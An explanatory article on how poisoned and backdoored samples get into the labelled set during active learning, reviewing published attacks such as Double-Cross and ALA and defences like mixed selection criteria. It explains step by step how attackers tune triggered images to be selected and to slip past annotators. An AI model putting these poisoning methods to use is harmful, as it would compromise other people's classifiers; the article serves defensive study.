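# Security-aware active learning: keeping poisoned samples out of the labelled set

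## What is active learning, and where can poisoned data enter it?

Active learning trains a machine-learning model in rounds, using the model to choose which unlabelled samples people should label next. It exists because raw data is often easy to collect but slow to label. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) reports that marking up a speech recording word by word can take ten times as long as the recording lasts, and marking up its individual speech sounds can take 400 times as long. Choosing samples well saves some of this work. In a test on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, a classifier reached 81% accuracy after training on 30 samples chosen by active learning, compared with 73% after training on 30 samples drawn at random.

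An attacker who can add samples to the collection and guess which ones the model will select can design samples to be chosen for labelling. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) warned in *Adversarial Active Learning* that active learning introduces new weaknesses and amplifies some that ordinary machine learning already has.

### One round of the loop

The usual setting has a small labelled set and a large pool, which is the collection of unlabelled samples from which the learner chooses. A round goes like this:

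1. The learner trains a model on the labelled set.
2. It runs the model on every sample in the pool and gives each one a score. The rule behind this ranking is the selection criterion (papers also call it an acquisition function or a query strategy).
3. It takes the top of the ranking, either a single sample or a batch.
4. An annotator, meaning the person or system that supplies labels, gives the class of each selected sample. Papers often say "oracle" instead.
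5. The learner moves the newly labelled samples into the labelled set and trains again.

The rounds continue until the labelling budget runs out or the model is good enough. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on this loop, used a typical setup in which the model selected 1% of the pool in each round, up to a total budget of 10%.

The standard active learning loop does not check labels. As Settles described it, the learner adds the new sample to the labelled set and continues with ordinary training. A bad sample therefore stays in the training data for every later round. It also influences which samples are selected next, because the retrained model produces the scores used to choose them.

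### Three ways to score uncertainty

The most common selection criterion is uncertainty sampling, which picks the samples whose class the current model is least sure of. *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026) still calls it the most popular method for choosing from a pool. Uncertainty sampling has three standard versions. In what follows, p₁(x) is the probability that the model gives to its top class for sample x, p₂(x) is the probability of the runner-up, and p(yₖ|x) is the probability of class k.

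- **Least confidence:** LC(x) = 1 − p₁(x). The learner picks the sample with the largest value.
- **Margin:** M(x) = p₁(x) − p₂(x). The learner picks the sample with the smallest value.
- **Entropy:** H(x) = −Σₖ p(yₖ|x) log p(yₖ|x). The learner picks the sample with the largest value.

Least confidence uses only the top class and margin uses the top two. Entropy uses the whole distribution, and it is highest when the probability is spread evenly. Three samples show how the scores can disagree (the entropy column uses natural logarithms):

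| Sample | Class probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | **0.60** | 0.10 | **1.09** |
| B | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | **0.01** | 0.74 |
| C | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

Entropy and least confidence pick sample A, whose class probabilities are nearly equal (the maximum entropy for three classes is about 1.10). Margin picks sample B, where the top two classes almost tie and the third has a probability near zero. None of the three scores picks C. With only two classes, all three select the sample whose probability is closest to one half.

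Settles found no criterion that was best overall in the published comparisons, and thought the best one may depend on the application. The differences matter to an attacker because a planted sample has to suit the criterion in use. An image built like sample B ranks at the top under margin but can rank below many ordinary samples under entropy.

Samples with a small margin lie near the decision boundary, the surface where the model's prediction changes from one class to another. Other selection criteria are based on disagreement among several models or aim for a varied batch that covers the pool. Most attacks and defences in this field start from uncertainty sampling because it is simple and widely used.

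### What the attacker wants

A poisoned sample is a training sample whose input or label an attacker has altered or planted to harm the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts poisoning attacks by the type of harm they aim to cause.

An availability attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. In an early example, attackers send spam containing many words that appear in normal email, so that a spam filter trained on it starts to treat those words as signs of spam. According to *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a review of the field, such messages caused very high false-positive rates when they made up as little as 5% of the training data.

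In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model give the wrong answer on one or a few chosen test inputs without changing its other answers. A backdoor is a learned fault that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern is present. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

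These aims call for different checks. NIST points out that ordinary accuracy figures will usually expose an availability attack, because the damage is large and general. They are close to useless for detecting a good backdoor. Zhi and colleagues found that models trained on poisoned and unpoisoned pools did not differ significantly in accuracy on clean images from the newly collected data.

Attacks also differ in who controls the label. In dirty-label poisoning, the sample carries a false label, supplied by the attacker or by someone else. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only the input, and an honest annotator still labels it correctly.

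A correctly labelled sample can still do harm, as in a clean-label backdoor attack. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify trucks as ships. He overlays a faint wave pattern on pictures of ships and adds them to the pool, where the annotator correctly labels them "ship". The model can learn to associate the pattern itself with ships, and then classify a truck with the same pattern as a ship. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than dirty-label ones, but they require much less of the attacker, who doesn't have to interfere with the labelling. This suits them to active learning, where the defender normally runs the annotation.

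Poisoning attacks also happen outside laboratories. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In another case NIST describes, someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, causing it to misclassify the family. Neither case is documented as an attack on active learning, but the targeted systems share a vulnerability with it because they retrain on fresh data from outsiders.

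### Four points of entry

**The initial labelled set.** This set is small, so each poisoned sample has a large effect. Three poisoned samples in a set of 30 make up a tenth of the first model's training data. That model also produces the first scores, so damage here can steer later selections. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) notes that an accidentally biased initial set may distort the predicted probabilities that uncertainty-based criteria depend on. An attacker could presumably cause the same distortion on purpose. But access is hard to get, and Zhi and colleagues set this route aside in their own work on the grounds that it typically takes an insider.

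**The pool.** Outsiders can reach the pool much more easily, especially when it is scraped from the web or submitted by users. It also gets less scrutiny, because active learning is meant to spare people from reviewing it all. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) shows that, in a related setting, malicious unlabelled samples equal to 0.1% of the dataset are enough to manipulate the trained model. That figure does not apply directly to active learning, because a semi-supervised model trains on the unlabelled data as well as the labelled data, whereas in active learning a planted sample must first be selected and shown to an annotator. Selection is therefore an extra hurdle for attackers unless the criterion favours their samples, and they can manipulate uncertainty scores to make this happen.

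The attack's success depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. Zhi and colleagues assumed an attacker who can read the current model's parameters and alter some incoming samples before they reach the pool, but who cannot change labels or the original training data. When they crafted the samples using a different model, the advantage over random selection largely disappeared.

Someone with access to the storage system could swap or edit a file after the learner selects it and before training begins. If this happens after annotation, the label is attached to an input the annotator never saw. This falls under what NIST calls training data control, the ability to insert or modify training samples. Changing the selection criterion cannot prevent it, because selection is already over. The remedies are ordinary security measures, such as access controls and records of where each file came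 from. Comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint at selection with its fingerprint before training would reveal the change.

Poisoned data can enter through the annotator's answers. Most research on active learning assumes that these answers are correct, as *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) notes in its review of defences. But real annotators make mistakes when they are tired or distracted, or when a sample is hard to label. A dishonest annotator can deliberately give any answer, which is a separate problem with its own defences.

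An attacker can also exploit both the pool and the annotator without bribing anyone. *Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) studies outsiders who plant images in the pool, meant both to be selected for labelling and to make honest annotators mislabel them.

### What selection can prevent, and what it cannot

A selection criterion scores each input x before it is labelled, using only x and the current model, so the score cannot depend on what the annotator will do. If the pool contains two identical copies of an image, and one will go to an honest annotator and the other to a dishonest one, both copies get the same score under any rule that uses only the input and the model.

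Some selection criteria do take possible labels into account, but only through the model's own guesses. Expected gradient length, one of the methods in Settles's survey, prefers samples that would change the model most. Since the true label is unknown at that point, it averages over the possible ones:

EGL(x) = Σₖ p(yₖ|x) · ‖∇ℓ(x, yₖ)‖

Here ‖∇ℓ(x, yₖ)‖ is the size of the training update that the sample would cause if its label were yₖ. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.98 and the attacker's false class 0.01. The update that the false label would cause is the one that would do the damage, but it enters the average with a weight of only 0.01.

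Selection cannot predict an arbitrary false label, but it can avoid inputs that look planted, for instance because they sit far from the rest of the data or carry traces of tampering. It can also avoid inputs that are likely to be mislabelled, such as images that a person could easily interpret in two ways.

Defenders therefore have a better chance, at least in principle, of catching clean-label poisoning before anyone labels the sample, because the attacker's changes are all in the input. When a dishonest annotator mislabels an ordinary image, the defender has nothing to detect until the label comes back, and then needs other tools, such as asking a second annotator.

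Avoiding ambiguous inputs also means skipping the samples that uncertainty sampling selects, which are often the ones a model can learn the most from. Much of the design work in this area is about how much of that learning to give up for security.

### Security-aware selection and its two tests

Security-aware selection weighs how suspect a sample is, or how predictable the choice is to an attacker, as well as how informative the sample is. A simple version for suspect samples ranks the pool by u(x) − λs(x), where u is an uncertainty score and s is a suspicion score, a number estimating without the label how likely the sample is to be poisoned. The constant λ sets how much informativeness the learner will give up for safety. To make choices less predictable, the learner can instead add randomness or vary the selection criterion, so that an attacker cannot tune his samples to a fixed rule.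 (When Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Active Learning*, use the phrase "robust active learning", they mean, as papers often do, something else: resistance to altered inputs at test time.)

Such a defence has to keep poisoned samples out of the labelled set while preserving the accuracy that active learning is meant to provide. The usual measure of how well it keeps them out is the poisoned selection rate, the share of the attacker's samples that the learner selects for labelling. Suppose a pool of 10,000 samples contains 50 poisoned ones and the budget is 1,000 labels. Random selection would pick about five of the 50, a rate of 10%, and poisoned samples would make up 0.5% of the new labels. A criterion that picks 45 of them has a rate of 90%, and poisoned samples make up 4.5% of the new labels. Random selection is therefore a natural baseline, and a defence has to bring the poisoned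 selection rate close to that baseline.

The measure of harm to the trained model depends on the attack. For an availability attack, it is the loss of accuracy on clean test data. For a targeted attack, it is whether the model gives the wrong answer for the chosen input. For a backdoor, it is the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

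Zhi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.698 between the share of poisoned samples selected and the attack success rate, which leaves about half of the variation in one unexplained by the other. In their main test, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the learner selected 89.4% of the poisoned samples under entropy and 35.5% under margin, a drop of about 60%. The attack success rate fell by less than a third, from 43.7% to 30.0%.

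An attack can also fail when many poisoned samples are selected. In one set of runs with a different trigger, a faint local patch, the attack success rate stayed around 10% even when the experimenters forced every poisoned sample into training. With ten classes, that is roughly the rate expected from a model with no backdoor. Against that attack, a defence could have cut the poisoned selection rate to zero with almost no effect on the attack success rate.

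## Why do ordinary selection criteria pick poisoned samples?

Anyone with the current model can compute an image's uncertainty score and alter the image until the score is high. The learner then ranks that image above ordinary ones and sends it for labelling. The score does not distinguish images that are naturally hard to classify from those altered to be hard.

If the learner takes the 100 highest-scoring samples each round, a poisoned sample only has to outscore the one that would otherwise come 100th. With random selection, the attacker can't make a sample more likely to be picked, however carefully he prepares it.

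Müller and Böttinger (2021) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* that active learning is in this sense harder to poison than ordinary training, because each poisoned sample must both be selected and damage the model. If honest people supply the labels, the alteration must also escape their notice. The published attacks differ mainly in how they meet these conditions and in how much the attacker has to know.

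Miller and colleagues posed the problem in 2014, in what they called an open-problem paper. They argued that security applications need active learning more than most, because people who try to evade a classifier keep changing their methods, so its owner constantly needs fresh labels. Active learning is therefore especially useful where somebody has a motive to abuse it. They proposed software for experiments, the Security-oriented Active Learning Testbed. Müller and Böttinger also credit them with an attack on simple linear classifiers, in which the learner selected poisoned samples with high probability and so lost accuracy.

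### Different images with the same feature vector

Müller and Böttinger's attack targets systems that combine active learning with transfer learning. In transfer learning, a large network already trained on other data turns each image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. A small classifier, called the head, then learns to sort these vectors into classes. When developers have only a few hundred labelled images, they often leave the large network unchanged and train only the head.

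The attacker has to know which large network the system uses, and this is often a public one. He doesn't need to know the head or the selection criterion, and he cannot falsify labels. He takes images from every class and adds to each image x a small change δ, chosen to minimise

‖f(x + δ) − μ‖ + β‖δ‖

Here f is the large network, and the constant β sets how strongly the search favours changes too small for the annotator to see. The target vector μ is the same for every image, and Müller and Böttinger set it to all zeros. A person still sees a bird, a horse and a dog in the altered images, but the head receives practically the same vector for all three.

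The head always makes the same prediction for the same vector. Suppose the annotator has correctly labelled equal numbers of these images from ten classes. The best-fitting prediction is then 10% for each class, which also has the highest possible entropy (ln 10, or about 2.30). Each correct label therefore helps keep the remaining poisoned images at the top of the ranking, whereas labelling usually makes a model more certain about similar samples. The attack also works from the first round, because clean images almost never produce an all-zero vector and the head's prediction for one is uncertain.

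In the experiments, the learner started with 20 clean labelled samples and chose 500 more from a pool that contained 500 poisoned ones. The tests used STL-10 (photographs in ten classes), CIFAR-10 and a set of ten spoken commands, each with a one-layer and a two-layer head.

| Dataset | Head | Poisoned samples selected | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | One layer | 100% | 86.2% | 34.7% |
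| STL-10 | Two layers | 86% | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | One layer | 100% | 43.2% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two layers | 83.2% | 42.8% | 34.1% |
| Spoken commands | One layer | 100% | 25.2% | 14.3% |
| Spoken commands | Two layers | 99.8% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

On all three datasets, the learner picked far more of the poisoned samples than random selection would have, which was 12.6% on STL-10 and under 2% on the other two. The loss of accuracy varied much more than the selection rate. On STL-10, the one-layer head lost 51 percentage points and the two-layer head lost 14, although the learner still chose 430 of the 500 poisoned images with the two-layer head.

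Part of the difference may come from wasted labels. The one-layer head used its whole budget on poisoned images, so it had only its 20 original clean samples to learn from. The two-layer head got 70 more clean samples, for 90 in total. Müller and Böttinger's figures don't separate the harm done by the poisoned images from the harm of losing labels for clean ones. If the lost labels account for most of the harm, a defence that kept even a modest part of the budget for clean images could recover a good deal of accuracy.

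Müller and Böttinger found that the attack stopped working when they trained the large network together with the head. But this defence needs many labelled samples, which an active learner doesn't have in its early rounds, and the attacker can fill the labelled set with poisoned samples in the meantime. Training both together also takes much more computation and risks overfitting. They left a better defence to future work.

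### Double-Cross: attacking through queries

The Double-Cross attack (Sanchez Vicarte et al., USENIX Security 2021) installs a backdoor. The attacker has no copy of the model but can send it images and see its outputs. In the easier version, the attacker sees the probability of each class and knows the selection criterion, while in the harder version the attacker sees only the predicted class.

The attacker uses the target model's answers to train a generator, a second network that produces trigger patterns. Training penalises patterns that are too visible or that leave the target model with a large margin between its top two classes. If the attacker can't see the probabilities, he instead rewards patterns that make the model misclassify the image, reasoning that a model is probably unsure about an image it gets wrong. The main test allowed up to about 520,000 queries.

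The attack also has to get past the annotator. In Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' experiments, this was in practice clean-label poisoning, because the images belonged to the class the attacker wanted. An image labelled "Rottweiler" showed a Rottweiler, and the annotator only had to overlook the faint pattern on top of it. The paper nevertheless describes the goal as misleading people into assigning the attacker's label, which suggests mislabelling.

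When they tried this on SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, paid workers gave 98.1% of the triggered images the label the attacker wanted and 99.1% of the clean images their correct label. All the triggered images also met the service's default selection rule, but that rule was lenient and sent any image with a margin below 0.5 for labelling. Human review is a weak safeguard here because the workers were only saying what an image showed and weren't told to look for tampering.

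On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the trained model assigned triggered test images to the attacker's class more than 90% of the time, although poisoned images made up less than 0.1% of its training data. The attack was weaker on small images when the attacker saw only predicted classes, with an average success rate of 68% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

### ALA: measuring the effect of the criterion

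Zhi and colleagues published an attack called ALA in August 2025 and tested it against several selection criteria, with random selection as a baseline. They present it as the first attack to exploit the selection criterion, which seems inconsistent with the two attacks from 2021. Their measurements are useful to defenders because they report the poisoned selection rate and the attack success rate separately.

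The scenario is a model that already works well and has to adapt to a new kind of data. Zhi and colleagues built the pool from ordinary test images, applying blur, noise and similar corruptions until the model misclassified each one. The attacker, who can read the model's parameters but can't change labels, proceeds as follows:

1. He ranks the incoming images by entropy, works down the list and labels them himself until he has enough from the class he wants the trigger to produce.
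2. He makes many slightly altered copies of each image, changing the noise, blur, brightness or contrast.
3. He adds the trigger to every copy and keeps the one with the highest entropy.
4. He strips the trigger from that copy and uses it to start another round of alterations, for up to 15 rounds.

The attacker needs the search because the trigger changes the model's prediction and can make the model confident about an image it was uncertain about. On CIFAR-10, a learner selecting by entropy picked 29.1% of the poisoned images without the search and 89.4% after 15 rounds of it.

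Zhi and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images, with a different network for each. Poisoned images made up 0.5% or 1% of the pool. The learner could request labels for 10% of the pool, in ten equal rounds, using entropy, margin, least confidence or random selection. They tested two triggers, a faint wave over the whole image and a faint local patch. They used each of the ten classes as the target in turn, ran everything three times and averaged the results.

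The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with the wave trigger and 0.5% poison. The two middle columns apply their selection rates to the earlier example of 50 poisoned images in a pool of 10,000, with a budget of 1,000 labels.

| Criterion | Poisoned selection rate | Poisoned images in the first 100 labels | Poisoned images in all 1,000 labels | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 95.8% | about 48 | about 48 | 48.2% |
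| Entropy | 89.4% | about 45 | about 45 | 43.7% |
| Margin | 35.5% | about 16 | about 18 | 30.0% |
| Random | 8.6% | fewer than 1 | about 4 | 16.4% |

Over the whole budget, entropy makes poisoned images nine times as common among the new labels as they are in the pool.

The first round is far more skewed towards poisoned images. Under entropy and least confidence, nearly half of the first 100 labels go to poisoned images, and almost none of the remaining 900 do. With 1% poison, there are 100 poisoned images, and least confidence picks about 82 of them in the first 100.

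The learner selects poisoned images early because the attacker tunes them to the model as it is before the first round. Retraining changes the model's scores, so poisoned images that missed the first batch lose much of their advantage. A defender who can closely inspect only one batch should therefore choose the first. This advice holds only if the attacker has a single chance to add images. An attacker who can read the retrained model and keep adding images can tune a new set for each round.

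The attacker tuned the poisoned images for entropy, and an image tuned for one criterion can rank low under another. This mismatch makes margin look much safer than the other two uncertainty criteria. On Fashion-MNIST, it brought the selection rate under margin down to 11.8%, close to random. These results don't show that margin is safe against an attacker who targets it directly, as the Double-Cross generator did with some success.

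### How much of the harm comes from selection?

On CIFAR-10, getting more poisoned images selected barely helped the attacker beyond a certain point. After five rounds of the attacker's search, a learner using entropy selected 75.9% of the poisoned images, and the attack success rate was 43.6%. After 15 rounds, the learner selected 89.4% of them, but the success rate was still only 43.7%. A defence would therefore have had to cut the selection rate below about 76% to make a noticeable difference.

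Zhi and colleagues also ran a reference test in which they forced every poisoned image into the first round of training, and the attack success rate was 46.0%. This figure is better read as roughly what 50 poisoned images can do to this model than as the "estimated upper bound" they call it. It can't be a strict bound, since the attack reached 48.2% under least confidence, which didn't select every poisoned image. On that reading, entropy and least confidence did almost nothing to limit the attack, because it succeeded about as often as if the attacker had put the images in the labelled set directly.

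The more alarming figure in the paper's abstract, an attack success rate of up to 94%, comes from SVHN with the wave trigger and 1% poison. In the same setting, random selection picked only 11.0% of the poisoned images, but the attack success rate was still 84.4%. The model evidently learns this trigger from very few examples, and manipulating the criterion added only about ten percentage points to the success rate. Even a defence that matched random selection perfectly would have left the model badly compromised.

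The patch trigger behaved differently again. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% poison, the learner selected 81.0% of the patched images under entropy, but the attack success rate was only 25.0%. Putting all of them in the labelled set at the start raised that rate to 55.1%. How much a given cut in the selection rate reduces attack success therefore depends on the trigger and the dataset.

Uncertainty sampling carries this risk without consistently improving accuracy over random selection. In the 0.5% wave-trigger runs on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images from the new data was 57.8% with random selection and 55.2% with entropy. On Fashion-MNIST, least confidence reached 53.0%, compared with 50.1% for random selection. Only margin sampling beat random selection on SVHN, by 1.4 percentage points.

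These are small gains for a much higher poisoned selection rate, and on CIFAR-10 random selection did better on both measures. The pool probably explains some of this. It contained only images that the model had got wrong, so even a random draw gave the model plenty to learn from. In a pool full of easy images, giving up uncertainty sampling would presumably hurt learning more.

### What the attacker has to know

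ALA's most important limit is that the attacker needs the model's current parameters. Zhi and colleagues found that images made on a model with a different architecture or different random starting values lose their advantage over random selection, both in how often they are selected and in how often the attack succeeds. Standard techniques for making attacks work across models, such as tuning the images on several models at once, didn't help.

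The proposed explanation is that models disagree about which images are uncertain, even when they perform equally well. Keeping the model's parameters secret therefore defends against this attack.

The 2021 attacks work without access to the model's private parameters. Müller and Böttinger's attacker needs only the public network that turns images into feature vectors, because his images already have matching feature vectors when they reach the private head. The Double-Cross attacker makes a very large number of queries instead of using the parameters. A private model can therefore still be vulnerable if it uses an unchanged public network or if strangers can query it without limit. Restricting queries and hiding class probabilities would at least hinder the second attacker, though the harder version of Double-Cross works without the probabilities.

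Keeping the selection criterion secret may offer some protection, since ALA's weaker results against margin suggest that an attack is less effective when it targets the wrong criterion. Zhi and colleagues suggest randomising or combining criteria for this reason. *Adversarial Learning* had already listed mixed strategies and active learning among its subjects in 2017. Zhi and colleagues did not test criteria that aim for a varied batch, but they warn that these may be vulnerable too. An attacker would need a different method for them, probably one based on distances between feature vectors.

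### Poisoning before and after selection

All these attacks put poisoned samples in the pool and rely on the learner to select them. *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Mendez, 2025), compares this approach with poisoning images after selection. In one set of runs, Mendez added triggers to random images in the pool, and in the other, to images the learner had already selected. She did not tune the images to make selection more likely.

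The comparison used a small image classifier that selected the images it was least confident about, 1,500 per round for 15 rounds. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR-10. There were two triggers: LIRA, a pattern of faint noise designed to fool the model, and WaNet, a slight warping of the image. These are the final attack success rates with 1% poison:

| Dataset | Trigger | Poisoned before selection | Poisoned after selection |
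|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LIRA | 86.78% | 99.72% |
| MNIST | WaNet | 98.60% | 99.98% |
| GTSRB | LIRA | 53.74% | 75.43% |
| GTSRB | WaNet | 62.81% | 86.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | LIRA | 81.47% | 87.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 50.95% | 89.30% |

Poisoning after selection also gave the higher rate in all six comparisons at 5% poison, though the gap ranged from 0.1 to almost 38 percentage points.

The 1% is a share of the pool in the before-selection column and a share of the selected images in the after-selection column, but this difference does not explain the gap. For CIFAR-10, the pool held 47,400 images and the learner labelled 22,500 of them. If it had picked triggered images as often as any others, about 225 of the 474 in the pool would have reached training, the same number as in the other set of runs. The learner may have selected fewer triggered images, selected them later, or selected ones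 that taught the trigger less well. Mendez measured attack success and clean accuracy but not the poisoned selection rate, so we can't tell from her results which explanation is right.

Her results suggest that selection can hinder an attacker who makes no effort to get poisoned samples selected. In the CIFAR-10 test with WaNet, selection was associated with a drop of 38 percentage points in attack success. But the attack still succeeded at least half the time in every 1% test. The learner was labelling nearly half the pool, so many triggered images could be selected by chance. A smaller labelling budget would make selection stricter.

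The right-hand column matters more to defenders because no selection criterion can lower its figures. Changing 1% of the selected images produced attack success rates between 75% and almost 100%. A selection-stage defence therefore also needs access controls and file checks between selection and training. Mendez notes that attackers usually lack the access needed to change selected images, but outsourcing the labelling or data collection could provide it.

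The thesis also points to a possible cost for attackers who do go through selection. In a separate experiment, Mendez poisoned images after selection and gave them false labels, choosing either those the model was surest about, those it was least sure about or a random set. With the small classifier on CIFAR-10 and 5% poison, the attack success rate was 89.8% for the surest images, 72.8% for random ones and 33.1% for the least sure. (Poisoning the surest images was also easier to notice, since it cost the model about nine percentage points of clean accuracy.)

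The attacker therefore faces a trade-off, because the uncertain images that a learner is most likely to select may be the least effective for planting a backdoor. It is unclear how far this applies to clean-label attacks. In ALA's main CIFAR-10 test, entropy selection with highly uncertain, correctly labelled poisoned images did almost as much harm as the run that forced every poisoned image into training.

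## Does mixing or randomising the selection criteria keep poisoned samples out?

If the learner sometimes ranks the pool in another way, an attacker who has tuned samples to one criterion wastes some effort. Game theorists call a random choice among several moves a mixed strategy. David Miller, Xinyi Hu, Zhicong Qiu and George Kesidis tested one in their 2017 workshop paper, *Adversarial Learning*, which still seems to be the only direct test of the idea. (A different Miller worked on the 2014 attack on linear classifiers.)

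In each round, their learner picks its selection criterion at random, using maximum expected utility with probability p and uncertainty with probability 1 − p. They also proposed replacing expected utility with random selection, but they report results only for the expected-utility version. They kept some uncertainty sampling because it is good at finding classes that nobody has labelled yet, such as a new kind of network intrusion.

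### Selecting by expected utility

Expected utility estimates how well the model would classify all the data, labelled and unlabelled, if the learner added a given candidate to the labelled set. For each candidate xᵢ and each possible label k, the learner retrains the model as if the annotator had answered k. It then computes

U(xᵢ) = Σₖ p(k|xᵢ) · (Aₖ + Bₖ) / N

Here p is a probability from the current model, p′ is the same probability after retraining, and N is the total number of samples. The two terms are:

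- **Aₖ = Σⱼ p′(yⱼ|xⱼ)**, summed over the labelled samples and the candidate. This is the probability that the retrained model gives to the labels the learner has or has assumed.
- **Bₖ = Σⱼ Σₘ p(m|xⱼ) · p′(m|xⱼ)**, summed over the rest of the pool. The labels are unknown here, so the current model's probabilities stand in for them.

The learner picks the candidate with the largest U. For example, the current model might give a pool sample a 70% probability of class 1 and a 30% probability of class 2. If retraining changes these to 90% and 10%, the sample contributes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 to B. The sample contributes 0.50 if they change to 50% and 50%, and 0.42 if they swap. On the unlabelled data, the score therefore favours candidates that increase the model's confidence in its current predictions.

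The attacker in these tests knows the labelled set, the pool and the current decision boundary. In each round, he shifts every labelled and pool sample onto the boundary, where the model is completely unsure, and plants the resulting point with the lowest U. Uncertainty sampling then picks his point ahead of every ordinary sample, because its distance from the boundary is zero. Expected utility should rank it near the bottom, because that learner selects for high U.

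### The two experiments

Both experiments used a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. The learner started with five labelled samples from each class and a pool of 190. It requested one label at a time and retrained after each, while the attacker planted one sample per round. The researchers averaged the results of ten trials with different starting samples and plotted them as error curves, without giving exact figures.

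In the first experiment, the samples came from two round Gaussian clouds in the plane, centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The best boundary is the vertical axis. When the learner used only uncertainty sampling, the planted points tilted the boundary and raised the error for about the first 15 labels. After that they did little harm, and new points lying on the nearly correct boundary may even have helped to refine it.

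The second experiment used 784-pixel MNIST images of the digits 5 and 6. Some of the planted images looked like a 5 and a 6 laid over each other. The attack slowed learning much more than it had on two-dimensional data.

Under attack, the error fell in both experiments as p rose from 0.25 to 0.75. On the digits, the mixture with p = 0.75 reduced the error quickly and steadily. Without an attack, the mixtures performed similarly. *Adversarial Learning* concludes that mixing does not significantly reduce accuracy or learning speed. That slightly understates the loss, because plain uncertainty sampling was the best method on the digits without an attack.

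Expected utility alone reduced the error fastest at first but ended with a worse boundary, with or without an attack. On two-dimensional data, it chose too many samples from one class. The way it scores pool samples may also contribute, since a criterion that favours the model's existing predictions can reinforce early mistakes.

Random selection resisted the attack in both experiments, but it ended up less accurate than the mixtures in the plane and learned poorly on the digits when there was no attack. Weaker learning is the usual drawback of random selection. In the plane, only about 16% of ordinary samples lie within one unit of the best boundary, so 20 random labels would include about three of them, and most of the others would go to points that the model already classifies correctly.

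How much accuracy random selection loses depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, Zhi and colleagues got slightly better accuracy from random selection than from entropy. Guo and colleagues compared 11 criteria on deep networks in 2021 and found that random selection produced the models most resistant to altered inputs at test time. Altered test inputs are a different threat from poisoning, but this result is another reason not to assume that random selection always gives a weaker model.

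The digit experiment probably overstates what this attack could do to a real project. The labels came from another support vector machine, trained on the whole dataset, which could only label each image a 5 or a 6. A person could refuse to label an image that shows both, as *Adversarial Learning* points out in its criticism of earlier attacks. Refusals would keep many of these images out of training whichever selection criterion was used, though the attacker would still have wasted the annotator's time.

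### How many planted samples get through

The experiments measured harm to the model. They measured the poisoned selection rate only for uncertainty sampling on its own, which picked the planted sample every time. The table gives rough estimates for the rest, assuming that the attacker succeeds in every uncertainty round and never in an expected-utility round. Over 20 rounds with p = 0.75, the learner uses uncertainty about five times, so the attacker has about five chances to get a poisoned sample selected instead of 20. The last column includes the ten samples the learner started with.

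| Selection | Planted samples selected, out of 20 | Share of the 30 labelled samples |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 20 | 67% |
| Mixture, p = 0.25 | about 15 | 50% |
| Mixture, p = 0.5 | about 10 | 33% |
| Mixture, p = 0.75 | about 5 | 17% |
| Random only | about 1 | under 4% |

Even the most cautious mixture in the table lets in about five times as many planted samples as random selection. The number of uncertainty rounds also varies from run to run. With p = 0.75, about one run in ten has eight or more.

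A larger pool doesn't help when random and uncertainty selection are mixed. With 19,000 ordinary samples instead of 190, random selection would almost never pick a planted one, but rounds that select by uncertainty would still pick whatever lies on the decision boundary. An attacker who can add a fresh sample every round gets about a quarter of the labels. Mixing does slow the attacker, who needs about 80 rounds to get 20 samples labelled, while the learner collects about 60 clean labels. This should weaken an attack on overall accuracy, but it helps less against a backdoor that the model can learn from a few examples.

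Zhi and colleagues' backdoor runs suggest that the benefit of selecting only about 25% of the poisoned images might vary widely between settings. On CIFAR-10 with the wave trigger and 0.5% poison, one set of runs using margin selected 24.3% of the poisoned images, and the attack succeeded 27.3% of the time, compared with 43.7% for entropy against the most heavily tuned images. On SVHN with 1% poison, margin selected 23.6% of the poisoned images, but the attack still succeeded 90.6% of the time. A mixture of criteria that lowered the selection rate to a similar level might therefore prevent over a third of the successful attacks in the CIFAR-10 setting but hardly any in the SVHN one.

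### An attacker who knows about the mixture

The attacker in the 2017 experiments knows a lot about the model but acts as if the learner always selected by uncertainty. He plants the point with the lowest expected utility, which the learner is least likely to select in the rounds that use expected utility. The experiments therefore show that mixing works against an attacker who doesn't know about it or doesn't react to it. An adaptive attacker would look for samples that rank high under both criteria.

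The attacker has some room to do this because every point on the boundary is equally uncertain. He can move along it towards points with higher expected utility, but each one would do less damage, and how much less is unknown. The learner also computes expected utility from its own model's predictions, which are often wrong when the model has only ten labelled samples, so a sample can score well and still make the model worse. Expected utility also favoured one class in the plane, which an attacker could presumably exploit by planting more samples of that class.

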